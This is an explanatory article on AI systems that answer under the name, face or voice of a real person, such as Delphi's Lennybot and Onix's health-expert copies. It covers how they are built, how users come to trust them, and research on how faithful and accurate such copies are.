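# Trust in AI systems presented as a known person

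## What does it mean for a known person to front a language model?

An AI copy is a system that answers questions under the name, face or voice of a specific real person (the named person). Companies and individuals now offer AI copies of podcasters, coaches, doctors, professors and chief executives. The named person had a reputation before the copy existed, and often an audience that felt attached to them. The copy's answers come from a general-purpose language model (the underlying model), like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. For users, the main questions are whether their trust in the named person carries over to the copy and how much of that trust the copy deserves.

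In *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (The Straits Times, 2026), the journalist Sarah Kessler describes calling Lennybot, the AI copy of Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a product management podcast and writes a newsletter with more than 1.2 million subscribers. Kessler wanted advice on launching a hypothetical peanut brittle company. In a voice much like Rachitsky's, Lennybot asked who the target customer was. When she said children, it objected that the real target was their parents.

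A language model wrote the reply and a speech synthesizer read it out; Rachitsky was not on the line. Lennybot runs on Delphi, a San Francisco company whose software searches an archive of Rachitsky's material and passes what it finds to the model. Nothing in the exchange shows whether Rachitsky has ever held a view on selling sweets to children. The point about parents is sensible, but an ordinary chatbot with no name attached could easily have made it. Lennybot has about 100 conversations a day, some with people Rachitsky himself has sent there.

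### How a copy works

A builder has three main ways to make a general model answer like a particular person: written instructions, retrieval and fine-tuning. Products often combine them, and many add a cloned voice or face, which comes from a separate model.

The cheapest way to make a language model speak as a known person is to give it written instructions. The model receives them before every conversation, and they cover things like the person's name, tone, opinions and off-limits topics. According to Delphi's help pages, owners of a Delphi copy can set it up as a Socratic guide or a warm mentor. If the model's training data already included the person's books and interviews, instructions alone can produce a passable imitation without the person's help or permission.

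Retrieval adds the person's own material. VentureBeat's *How AI digital minds startup Delphi stopped drowning in user data* sets out Delphi's version. Software first cuts the person's articles, transcripts and posts into short passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a user asks something, the software turns the question into a vector too and looks for the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness between a question $q$ and a passage $p$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

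$$\frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert},$$

which approaches 1 as the two line up. The software pastes the best matches into the underlying model's input along with the question, and the model writes a reply. At Delphi the search nearly always takes less than a tenth of a second. Small copies draw on a few thousand vectors, and the largest on millions. However good the search, the model still composes the reply.

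A copy's owner can set how far its replies may stray from the archive. Delphi's founder, Dara Ladjevardian, described three options on an investor's podcast (Sequoia Capital, *Delphi’s Dara Ladjevardian*). The copy can answer only when the archive directly addresses the question, which Ladjevardian thinks suits people in medicine. It can draw on the internet, or it can predict what the person might say about something new. His example of prediction is a copy of his grandfather, an Iranian businessman who never spoke about AI. If a user asks it how to run an AI company, the model makes a guess, perhaps a good one, by extrapolating from the grandfather's book about how he started an oil business in uncertain times.

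A chatbot copy of a person can lack that person's views on some topics even when it is built on a large archive. In *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots*, the journalist McCracken describes testing a copy built on more than 5,000 of McCracken's own articles, podcasts and posts. It had nothing on McCracken's opinion of Apple's upcoming software, and old reviews of obsolete products were of little use.

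Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself. The builder splits transcripts into pairs of questions and the person's answers, then continues training the model on them. This adjusts the model's weights so that its output is closer to the person's phrasing and habits of argument. Fine-tuning captures the person's manner well but their positions less reliably, because the tuned model can produce a sentence in the person's style that the person never said and would reject.

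Companies use "training" loosely here. Delphi's help pages use it for uploading content, but VentureBeat describes a system that searches a stored archive. Onix, a Montreal company, sells AI copies of health professionals. Its chief executive, Bennahum (2026), writes in *I was one of the internet's first influencers* of a custom AI "trained exclusively" on an expert's know-how. Taken literally, this is implausible, because language models learn to write from trillions of words, and one software executive in The Straits Times' report had about two million to give his copy. In *Trade-offs and transparency*, the investor and journalist Dyson more plausibly describes an onix (the company's word for a copy) as having the language skills of a standard chatbot and working from a small body of material that the expert has approved.

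A cloned voice or face does not determine what the system says. A voice model trained on recordings of a person can read out any text, and companies such as HeyGen and Synthesia sell the equivalent for video. AI Andrew, a copy of the computer scientist and online teacher Andrew Ng, uses models from three companies. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), Google's Gemini generates the chat replies, Anthropic's Claude writes the text of voice messages, and ElevenLabs turns that text into speech. An operator can also change the underlying model while keeping the name and voice. Delphi's early copies apparently ran on OpenAI's technology while the company planned a move to open-source models, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Delphi wants to create digital clones of influencers*.

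### Licensed, unlicensed, posthumous and workplace copies

*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the target, whom a system simulates, from the operator, who builds or runs the system, and the interactor, who talks to it. AI copies differ mostly in what the target has agreed to and in the interactor's relationship to the target.

In a licensed copy, the named person has agreed to let their identity be used. Matthew AI, a Delphi copy of the relationship coach Matthew Hussey, draws on 17 years of his material and was launched by his own company. A person can agree to a copy without closely supervising it, because Delphi lets assistants and team members set one up for someone who has explicitly approved it. Delphi says setup can take as little as ten minutes, although most people need a few hours.

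Unlicensed copies are made without such an agreement. The dietitian Ashley Koff told Dyson that her patients were asking general chatbots for her professional opinion, and that the chatbots were "pretending to be me." Grammarly's Expert Review, a commercial example, attached real writers' names to AI feedback without asking them. Delphi also began with unlicensed copies. Ladjevardian's first attempt, in 2021, let visitors talk to versions of the investors Naval Ravikant and Marc Andreessen. Later copies brought three cease-and-desist letters before the company decided it needed people's consent.

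A dead person can't correct the answers their AI copy gives or withdraw from it. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Delphi* lists foundations of figures such as Ayn Rand among Delphi's users, and there are also AI copies of the late Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese adviser on university admissions. Ladjevardian has said that a copy of a dead person needs permission from the estate or foundation that owns the identity, unless the name is in the public domain. McCracken chatted with a Delphi copy that opened with "Hi, I'm Abraham Lincoln. How can I help?"

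A workplace copy usually has the named person's agreement. It differs from other copies in that the user works with or for that person. The clearest example is at the cryptocurrency company Circle, where employees can consult a copy of the chief executive. The start-up Sensay plans to make copies of departing employees that their employers could consult after they leave.

### What Delphi, Onix and Circle offer

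Delphi's paying customers include both the named persons and their audiences. In mid-2025 McCracken found a free tier, limited to text chat and 100,000 words of material, and paid tiers at $79, $399 and $2,499 a month. Owners could charge for conversations and keep at least 85% of the proceeds. They can also promote their products during conversations. On the Sequoia podcast, the investor Jess Lee recalled that when she asked the copy of Mark Hyman, a physician, about blood tests, it suggested trying Function Health, a testing company Hyman co-founded. When McCracken asked the same copy about a personal health matter, it recommended a healthcare provider instead of answering.

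Delphi allows no fictional personas. It says openly that this is because "authenticity fuels trust" and users engage more when they know a real person stands behind the guidance, but it publishes no data to support this. Ladjevardian (2024) promised in *Digital Identity Protection* that the copies "always admit they're AI if asked," which leaves out users who do not ask. Some owners disclose that the copy is AI without being asked. The copy of Arnold Schwarzenegger opened its call on the Sequoia podcast as "AI Arnold," and Hussey chose the name Matthew AI to keep expectations in check. McCracken easily recognized Lennybot as artificial because it kept repeating the same phrases, but he thought its hiring tips, which came with links to Rachitsky's newsletter and podcasts, were solid.

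Freedman (2026) reported in *New App Puts AI Versions of Popular Doctors In Your Pocket* that Onix launched in April 2026. When Dyson wrote about it, the service had text-only copies of 17 physicians and other health professionals, who set their own subscription prices and keep 70% of the revenue. Its chief technology officer told Dyson that the copies do not diagnose or prescribe, use only material the expert has approved, and refer anything clinical to the user's own provider. Onix's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the guidance is "built from real experts" and that the service does not replace a doctor. The company uses "experts" for both the people and their copies, but does not call the copies "doctors."

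Dyson tried Koff's copy both as a reporter and as a prospective investor. The copy gave a short tutorial on electrolytes, asked about diet, and suggested drinking eight ounces of water and timing how long it took to need the toilet. Dyson wanted to discuss how GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic fit into prevention and treatment, but the replies kept returning to Dyson's own situation. Dyson found a phone call with Koff the next day "much more satisfying," but still concluded that the copy was in many ways better than the average doctor. One session by a prospective investor is weak evidence for that conclusion.

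The Circle bot started as a writing assistant. Jeremy Allaire, the chief executive, built it with Claude from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, and called it the "Jeremy Allaire skill." In Anthropic's usage, a skill is a folder of instructions and reference files that Claude loads when a task calls for them, so the bot probably involves no retraining of the model. Allaire liked its drafts enough to open it to more than 1,000 employees, who can try ideas on it before taking them to him. He told The Straits Times it was for anyone "who wants to have a dialogue with me." An employee who takes that phrase literally has more at stake than Lennybot's callers do, because a chief executive's opinion can amount to an instruction.

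### Trust, reliance, deference and attachment

From here on, trust means a user's belief that an adviser is able, honest and well-meaning. Reliance means acting on advice, whether or not the user claims to trust its source. One can occur without the other. For example, a caller might dismiss Lennybot as a gimmick and still follow its advice to redesign the peanut brittle packaging for parents. Trust transfer occurs when trust in one party extends to another party associated with it. Delphi's rule about real people is based on the assumption that this happens.

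Deference is narrower than trust. It means adopting someone else's judgment in place of one's own because of who one thinks gave it. A researcher can detect it by keeping the wording of the advice the same and changing the name attached to it. If people follow the advice more often under Rachitsky's name than under no name, the name caused the difference.

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See gave the standard account of when trust in a machine is appropriate. They called trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People misuse a system they trust too much and neglect a helpful one they trust too little. Lee and See also wanted trust to have good resolution, meaning that differences in capability should produce differences in trust.

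Calibrated reliance means following each answer if it is right and rejecting it if it is wrong. In a hypothetical example, a copy gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A user who follows 80 of them without regard to quality can expect to follow 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. The amount of reliance matches the copy's accuracy, but the user is as likely to follow a wrong answer as a right one. If the user followed 95 answers because of the copy's famous name, they would expect to follow 76 right answers and 19 wrong ones, and would be no better at telling them apart.

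Parasocial attachment is a one-sided bond with a media figure who does not know the person who feels it. The idea goes back to Donald Horton and Richard Wohl, who in 1956 described how radio and television performers addressed their audiences as if in private conversation. Viewers could come to feel that they knew the performer, although the performer controlled the exchange. With an AI copy, the user can talk back, and on Delphi a logged-in user gets replies that take account of earlier conversations, but the named person may still not know the user exists. Attachment also differs from trust, since a fan can adore an actor but ignore the actor's views on vaccines.

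### Presence, approval and fidelity

Users can mistakenly believe that the named person is answering now (the presence belief), that the person has checked or endorsed the answer (the approval belief), or that the system answers as the person would (the fidelity belief). Evidence on who holds which belief is limited. It consists of stories about copies of real people from founders, investors and a few journalists, none of whom measured what users thought.

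The known person is not normally present in the conversation, and many users seem to know that. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Ladjevardian described a man who calls the copy of Ladjevardian and talks to it for an hour in Hungarian. He said such callers "know it's not me" but speak to it as if it were. He also said that customers' mothers had often mistaken a copy for their own child. On Delphi, a copy's owner can "hop into conversation at anytime," according to the slides in Delphi's *LLM Orchestration*, so a user cannot always rule out that the person has joined.

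A known person may approve of the copy's existence, its source material or a particular answer, and a user may mistake one kind of approval for another. Koff has spent hours each week for more than six months choosing and adding material for her copy. But neither Onix nor its experts can open the vault that holds a user's information, Freedman reports, so Koff has no routine way to check what the copy tells a subscriber. Delphi's owners can review conversations unless they switch on anonymity for users, but only after the user has received the advice. Under DeepLearning.AI's terms, Ng does not read or review AI Andrew's conversations.

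Fidelity is harder to judge from the outside. Olteanu and colleagues separate a target's form (appearance and style) from content (what the target might say or do). A good voice clone is strong evidence of fidelity in form but almost none of fidelity in content. DeepLearning.AI describes AI Andrew in its terms as built from Ng's ideas and teachings, but also states there that the outputs do not reflect his views. Even a faithful copy will give bad advice if the person it copies does.

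A user can reject one of these beliefs and still hold the others. Founders who work with James Buckhouse, a design partner at Sequoia, sometimes text his AI copy and then text him to ask whether the answer is right. They know the copy is not Buckhouse but think it is close enough to him to be worth consulting, and they go to him for the approval it cannot give. Most users cannot text the named person to check. A subscriber to Matthew AI can tell from the name alone that they are not talking to Hussey himself. The subscriber may still believe that he stands behind the answers, because his company launched the product, and that he would give the same ones, because it draws on 17 years of his work. An identity label, which says only that the user is dealing with AI, contradicts the presence belief but not this subscriber's other two beliefs.

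## How much trust does a person's AI copy deserve?

The Matthew AI subscriber who believes Hussey would give the same answers is probably right about some and wrong about others. How much trust the copy deserves depends partly on how often its answers match the ones he would give. It also depends on how good Hussey's own advice is, and on how well the underlying model answers when it has no relevant material from him.

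### A simple model of a copy's accuracy

Suppose a copy reproduces the named person's judgment on a share $q$ of the questions users ask. The person gives the right answer to a share $h$ of questions. Everything else falls to the underlying model, which is right a share $m$ of the time. The copy's expected accuracy is then

$$q \cdot h + (1 - q) \cdot m$$

Suppose a coach is right 90% of the time ($h = 0.90$) and the model 70% of the time ($m = 0.70$). If the copy reproduces the coach's judgment on 60% of questions, its expected accuracy is $0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.70 = 0.82$. If it does so on only 10% of questions, its expected accuracy is $0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.9 \times 0.70 = 0.72$. Both versions could have the same name, voice and photograph, so a user has no easy way to tell which one they are talking to.

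The same model with no name attached would get 70%. Subtracting $m$ from the formula leaves $q(h - m)$, the accuracy that the coach's involvement adds, which is 12 percentage points in the more faithful copy and 2 in the other. That is also how much extra confidence the name justifies. A subscriber who thinks the copy is as good as the coach expects 90% and over-trusts it by 8 points or by 18. A subscriber who dismisses it as a chatbot expects 70% and under-trusts it by 12 points, or by only 2 when $q = 0.1$.

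Fidelity can also make a copy less accurate. Suppose a popular coach is right only 60% of the time and the model 85% of the time. The copy's expected accuracy is 0.825 at $q = 0.1$ and 0.70 at $q = 0.6$, both below the plain model's 0.85. A fan who over-trusts this copy may judge its fidelity correctly but overestimate the coach's accuracy.

Some users want to know what the person thinks, whereas the discussion so far has judged answers by whether they are correct about the world. A Circle employee who asks the Allaire bot how Allaire would react to a plan needs his likely reaction, even if that reaction would be a mistake. This employee needs fidelity, so an answer wiser than Allaire's own would be a failure.

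The formula also assumes that whether the copy reproduces the person on a given question is unrelated to whether the person, or the model, would get that question right. This probably doesn't hold exactly. A doctor's archive mostly covers the doctor's specialty, where the doctor is right more often than usual, so the formula may understate the copy's accuracy there. But the questions outside the archive may be unusual ones that the model also tends to get wrong. If the model gets 55% of those right instead of 70%, the first coach's copy falls from 82% to 76% at $q = 0.6$. The assumption would be unnecessary if $h$ and $m$ could be measured separately on the two groups of questions.

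An average is also a poor guide to single answers. The 82% copy mixes the coach's answers, which are 90% reliable, with the model's, which are 70% reliable, and gives them all in the same voice. Someone who wants to be at least 80% sure before acting should follow the coach's answers and check the model's, but they would first have to know which is which. The formula covers only ability, and an accurate copy can still steer people toward its owner's products.

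### How faithful are copies of real people?

No company seems to have published a value of $q$ for a commercial copy. The value is hard to measure because a copy's answer can match the person's just by being sensible, and Lennybot's point about parents may be an example. A good test therefore has to compare the copy with the same model given no information about the person.

The closest evidence comes from simulations of ordinary people answering surveys. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 1,052 US adults. An AI voice interviewer interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. They also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated the survey questions and games two weeks later. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that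 person's material into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate them. The study first appeared in 2024, but its current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

The main test used questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers withheld each participant's answers to the target questions and removed questions that overlapped with the interview. Simulations based only on demographic facts such as age, race and politics picked the participant's exact answer 60.4% of the time, barely better than the 59.3% scored by always picking the most common answer in the sample. Simulations based on the interview and surveys reached 72.8%. The participants themselves gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time, so the richer simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between always picking the most common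 answer and matching the participants' own consistency.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), by a large team based mostly at Columbia University, reports weaker results. The team invited back people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences. These people took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, political donations and luxury goods, and the team gave the same questions to simulations built from their earlier answers. Across 164 outcomes, the simulations scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match, but random answers scored 0.629. The measure gives a lot of credit for near misses. For example, if a person picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation picks 6, the score is 0.833.

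| Source of the answer | Exact matches in Park and colleagues | Closeness in Peng and colleagues (0 to 1) | Correlation with the person in Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | – | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with demographics only | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with all the personal material | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | – | – |

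In the Columbia test, giving a model 500 answers about a person improved closeness by 0.014 over giving it no information about them, and by a statistically insignificant 0.002 over giving it only demographics. The correlation rose more clearly, though it stayed low. Correlation can improve even when closeness doesn't. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A demographic simulation might answer 3 for both, while fuller simulations answer 3 and 5. The fuller simulations get the order right, which is useful to a market researcher sorting customers, but each is still one point off, and closeness matters more to someone who consults a single copy.

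The studies also differ on whether a simulation resembles its target more than it resembles the underlying model. Peng and colleagues found that the simulations' answers differed from the plain model's by an average of 17.5% of the scale and from the person's by 25.2%. Park and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got the opposite result for their richest simulations, which matched the person 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% of the time. Their demographic simulations were closer to the generic simulation, as in Peng and colleagues' study, matching it 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time.

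Better models might explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The Columbia team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no setup produced a correlation above 0.232. A more likely reason is that Park's test questions were closer to the source material. Park's team predicted survey attitudes partly from other survey attitudes, whereas the Columbia participants faced new studies with new stimuli. Park's results on the economic games support this explanation, because the interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions there. The average error was 0.29 on a 0-to-1 scale, against 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.28 for guessing the average choice. What people say about themselves in an interview may not reveal much about what they do with money.

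If so, the same copy's $q$ varies with the question. It should be high for questions close to the archive and lower for those further away, where the answers become more like the plain model's. Even a two-hour interview leaves a lot uncovered. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten.

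More material may not help much either. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary without the person's way of talking, it was 68.7%. Most of the benefit came from a modest number of facts about the person, and very little from their phrasing. If this carries over to commercial copies, an archive of millions of words or a convincing manner is only weak evidence that a copy is accurate. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) also found that the material doesn't have to be collected for the purpose. Simulations built from an existing German household survey reached accuracy of the same order as those built from purpose-made interviews, although "the same order" could include sizable differences.

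The simulations in the Columbia studies made systematic errors. They leaned toward socially acceptable answers, did worse on politics, and varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A named person who is popular for blunt or unusual opinions may therefore be especially hard to copy. The simulations also tended to get factual questions right that their human counterparts got wrong. This is a defect for a researcher who wants to predict people, but it helps a user who wants good advice, because the simulation's answer is more accurate than the person's would be.

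These participants were private individuals whom nobody was asking for advice. An older study, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), tested a model of a public intellectual. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. They showed 25 experts on Dennett's work his real answer to each question alongside four from the model. The experts picked the real answer 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

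GPT-3 is an old model, and a current one would probably be harder to catch. But the test mainly measured whether text sounds like Dennett, and the researchers warned that the model didn't reliably give his views. The experts' mistakes are more worrying than the model's, because the experts knew Dennett's work well and had his real answer in front of them, yet still chose a fake about half the time. A subscriber to a commercial copy normally sees only one answer, with nothing to compare it to.

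### Does playing an expert make the model more accurate?

Recent tests suggest that telling a model to be a distinguished doctor doesn't make it answer factual questions more like one, so this sort of prompt probably doesn't raise $m$ on factual questions where the copy can't reproduce the person. Guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages such prompts, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*.

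In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave six models graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, with and without an instruction such as "You are a world-class physics expert." Expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy, and those from the wrong field sometimes lowered it. Personas with little knowledge, such as a young child or toddler, often lowered it too. This makes sense if a persona can lead a model to leave out some of its knowledge but can't add to that knowledge.

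*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, the model was asked how likely two dice are to total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly noted that only one of the 36 outcomes is too low, but with a mathematician's persona it counted nine. The researchers suggest that the persona text may push the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts.

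The same personas often made open-ended answers look better. When another language model graded the answers, long expert personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including science and extracting information from text, but lowered them in coding, mathematics and the humanities. Hu and colleagues say the science persona added no knowledge but gave the answers a more structured format, which the grader scored higher. This makes it harder to judge how far to trust a copy, because its answers may become more polished and less accurate at the same time.

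The effects varied across the six models. Two that their developers had trained to imitate a reasoning model's worked solutions did better overall with a persona, but nearly any persona helped, so expertise can't have been the reason. Some of the models were also small by current standards, and the size of the loss may be different in the models behind commercial copies. All the experiments used invented experts with no archive, whereas a copy like Koff's can retrieve passages that contain the relevant facts, which might raise accuracy even if the persona doesn't.

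The $m$ in the formula should be the model's accuracy while it plays the person, which could be lower than its accuracy without a role. In the first example, suppose the role lowers the model's accuracy by four points, close to the 3.6-point drop from the short persona on MMLU. Then $m$ is 0.66, and at $q = 0.1$ the copy's expected accuracy is $0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.9 \times 0.66 = 0.684$. That is worse than the plain model's 0.70, even though the coach is far more accurate than the model. The copy has to reproduce the coach's judgment on at least one question in six to match the plain model.

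Scherr (2026), in *AI conversation audit*, generated 1,320 answers to health questions from three OpenAI models. Half of the questions included a remark such as "I saw a social media influencer talking about how to cope with depression," and Scherr concludes that this "framing" lowered the quality of the answers. The models never played an influencer, so the study doesn't test how much trust a person's AI copy deserves.

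Scherr's audit measured length, readability, emotional tone and signs of bias but did not check whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't estimate how accuracy changes when a model answers under an influencer's name. Across the three models, mentioning an influencer made answers slightly harder to read and about 17 words longer on average, compared with a typical length of 318 words, although the oldest model's answers got shorter. Scores from an automated bias detector fell slightly, which would normally count as an improvement. The paired questions also differed in substance. One person asks how to manage blood sugar, while the other adds that an influencer claims a herbal extract can cure diabetes. A responsible answer to the second person has to address the extract, so extra length isn't obviously a fault.

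What users say about themselves can affect accuracy, however. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested six models on five sets of factual questions after adding a description of the person asking. On a set of biomedical research questions, descriptions unrelated to the topic cut a model's accuracy by up to 55% of its original level. Descriptions that fitted the topic improved accuracy for almost all the models. These models weren't presented as a known person, but people presumably tell a copy of their favorite coach a good deal about themselves, and some copies remember it. Two subscribers could then get answers of different quality to the same question.

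### Why a doubtful user can't tell what went wrong

Users of most products learn when to trust them by noticing when they fail. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, argue that this does not work for what they call twin agents, which answer on behalf of a colleague who is unavailable. Their argument comes from design discussions for a simulated workplace, and they have not yet tested it on users.

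If a Circle employee asks the Allaire bot about a plan to expand into a new country and the bot firmly opposes it, the employee may be surprised, because Allaire has always seemed keen on expansion. The reply could have any of three causes, and the employee can't tell which from the reply alone. The bot may have an incomplete or inaccurate picture of Allaire, which Andersson and Elmqvist call a schema gap. Allaire may really oppose such plans without the employee knowing it, which they call an epistemic gap. Or the model may have made an ordinary error, such as inventing a fact or drifting off course, which they call a model artifact.

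Each explanation calls for a different reaction. If the bot misrepresents Allaire's views, the employee should discount what it says about expansion from now on. If the employee misunderstood Allaire, they should drop the plan or prepare a better case for it. If the model made a one-off mistake, asking again may be enough. When the employee wants advice, it is also possible that the bot represents Allaire perfectly and Allaire is mistaken. The list leaves this out because it covers only what the person thinks.

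Andersson and Elmqvist conclude that the conditions under which a twin agent fails are "structurally unlearnable", because colleagues have no independent access to the person's real views. This seems too strong. The founders who use Buckhouse's copy can check with him, and Circle's employees can eventually take an idea to Allaire. His response shows whether the bot was wrong or the employee had misjudged him. If the bot was wrong, asking it the same question several times offers a clue to why. An answer that changes suggests a random slip, while one that stays the same suggests a wrong picture of Allaire, although models can also make the same mistake consistently.

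Asking the person can be difficult. People use a copy because the person is busy, and an employee may not want to tell the chief executive that his bot sounds wrong. Andersson and Elmqvist rightly say that doubting a colleague's copy is socially awkward in a way that doubting a spreadsheet isn't. One of their suggestions is an interface that traces an answer to something the person wrote. Their pessimism is much more justified for the subscribers of a famous coach, who can't text the coach at all.

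A user can also judge a copy's advice by its results. If Kessler had launched the peanut brittle company and aimed the packaging at parents, she could have gotten some idea from sales of whether Lennybot's advice was good, but not of whether Rachitsky agreed with it. That may be enough for a user who only wants good advice, since they can learn how accurate the copy is without learning why. But it takes many outcomes to tell 82% from 72%, and a person launches few companies. With health advice, the results may take years to show up or have several possible causes.

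The company behind a copy is in a much better position than any user. It could put 100 new questions to the named person, the copy and the plain model, and collect the person's answers before they see the others. Suppose the copy agrees with the person on 70 questions and the plain model on 50. If the copy does no better than the plain model on questions where it fails to reproduce the person, then the share it reproduces is

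$$q = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.4$$

Outside experts could grade all three sets of answers, which would also give estimates of $h$ and $m$. Fidelity probably varies by subject, so the company would need to sample the questions that users really ask. It would also need to repeat the test whenever it changed the underlying model. For a dead person, it could keep some writings out of the archive and check whether the copy predicts the views in them, although this can't show what the person would have thought of later events.

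## Does a familiar identity raise trust when the system stays the same?

Subscribers see a name, often a face, and plausible answers, but never the results of a test like that. In the few experiments on copies of celebrities, users rated the same service as more trustworthy when it came with a famous identity. There is much less evidence that the identity made users act on what the copy told them, because most of the researchers asked about impressions and intentions.

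### Why a known name might raise trust

Trust transfer depends on the link a user sees between the person and the copy. A subscriber to Matthew AI, for example, may believe that Matthew Hussey has approved its answers or would give the same ones. If such beliefs raise trust, trust should fall when users learn that the link is weaker than they thought, as when a user of AI Andrew reads in the terms that Andrew Ng does not review its conversations.

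According to source credibility, an older idea from persuasion research, people are easier to persuade when they see the speaker as expert and trustworthy. Most marketing researchers add attractiveness. On this account, a user treats the copy itself as the speaker and judges it on those qualities. Expertise should then help mainly where it is relevant, so Ashley Koff's name should make advice about electrolytes more persuasive, but not advice about hiring.

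The halo effect is the tendency for a good impression of one quality to spread to unrelated ones. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers who rated a man highly on physique also tended to rate him highly on intelligence and character. In the same way, an actor's charm might make an AI copy of him seem better at sorting out a billing problem. The effect doesn't depend on what people believe about how the copy was made, so explaining how the copy works might not remove it.

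All of these could operate at once, and a higher trust rating doesn't show which produced it. They differ in how much of the extra trust is warranted. Trust transfer can be justified when $q(h - m)$ from the previous section is large, meaning the copy often reproduces the person's judgment and the person is much more accurate than the model. Nothing in the formula justifies extra trust that comes only from a pleasant face.

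### A digital Hugh Jackman in customer service

The most direct evidence comes from a project on customer service agents with the face and voice of the actor Hugh Jackman. In *Celebrity-as-a-Service*, Yuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with digital humans, computer-generated figures that look and talk like people. Some resembled a celebrity and others did not, but all provided the same quality of service. Users rated the celebrity version as more capable, benevolent and trustworthy, and engaged with it more.

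An earlier conference version, *Celebrity at Your Service* (2023), describes a single experiment in more detail. The researchers created the digital Jackman with neural rendering, in which a neural network generates the moving image. They measured ability, benevolence and integrity separately, and all three were higher when users saw the agent as a celebrity. Users who thought the agent more trustworthy were more inclined to use the service.

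The higher ability ratings are the hardest to justify. Jackman is famous for acting and singing, and neither career suggests he would be good at handling customer complaints. His judgment also played no part in the replies, so $q$ in the formula was zero and his likeness justified no extra confidence. The simplest explanation is a halo effect, in which liking or admiration for Jackman raised ratings of a skill he has never demonstrated.

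A more charitable explanation is that users made a reasonable guess. A company that can afford Jackman is probably serious, and a star with a reputation to protect might not let a bad service use his face. Users would then be transferring their trust in Jackman to the service because he approved it. But a star can agree to be copied without checking the copy's answers, so his approval is only modest evidence that the copy gives good advice.

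Users may also have underrated the agent with an unknown face, in which case the extra trust in the Jackman version might have been closer to the right level by accident. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare users' expectations with how often the agent was right, and there is no similar benchmark for ratings of benevolence or integrity.

The 2023 result calls for some caution because "perceived celebrity" is itself a user rating. Someone in a generous mood may rate an agent as both more famous and more capable, without one causing the other. This objection applies less to the 2026 results, which compare agents that did and did not resemble a celebrity.

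The celebrity version's advantage doesn't seem to have depended on users believing that Jackman was present. It did better whether AI or a human operator controlled it, and few users can have thought that Jackman himself was answering when AI was in control. In the 2023 experiment, users saw AI-controlled agents as less benevolent than human-controlled ones but were more willing to use them, so one component of trust can fall while willingness to use a system rises. People might well prefer software for simple requests because benevolence doesn't matter to them there.

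### How much of this is fame, and how much is the face?

A realistic face could raise trust even if nobody recognized it, so a fair test of fame has to compare a famous face with an unknown one of similar quality. *Less Artificial, More Intelligent* provides some evidence of what a face does without fame, from unnamed agents doing simple customer service tasks. Digital humans that had communication problems produced more affinity than ordinary chatbots but were otherwise similar to them. Participants preferred a human agent on a video call to a digital human, but the researchers found no difference once they accounted for visual quality. Comparing a Lennybot phone call with a text chatbot would mix the effects of Lenny Rachitsky's identity with the effects of having a voice.

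Making a copy of a familiar figure more recognizable may not make people trust it more. In *What Makes a Virtual Celebrity Agent Trustworthy in VR?*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2026) built virtual-reality versions of Sheldon Cooper, the physicist in the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. They varied the figure's visual style and whether it spoke with a cloned or synthetic voice. The voice affected how familiar and realistic the agent seemed, but the researchers detected no effect on trust. Visual style affected all three. With only 30 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of voice on trust. Sheldon Cooper is also a fictional character whose expertise is scripted, so the result may not apply to copies of real people.

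The Jackman project has since moved from customer service to health. The University of Warwick's *Remaking Public Service* reports on a seminar by Alan Dennis, one of the researchers. His team compared a digital Jackman with an unknown digital human, each delivering a message about skin cancer. Both Jackman's likeness and the ability to interact with the figure raised trust in the message and made the experience more enjoyable. People who trusted the message more also intended more strongly to follow the advice, such as getting a skin check.

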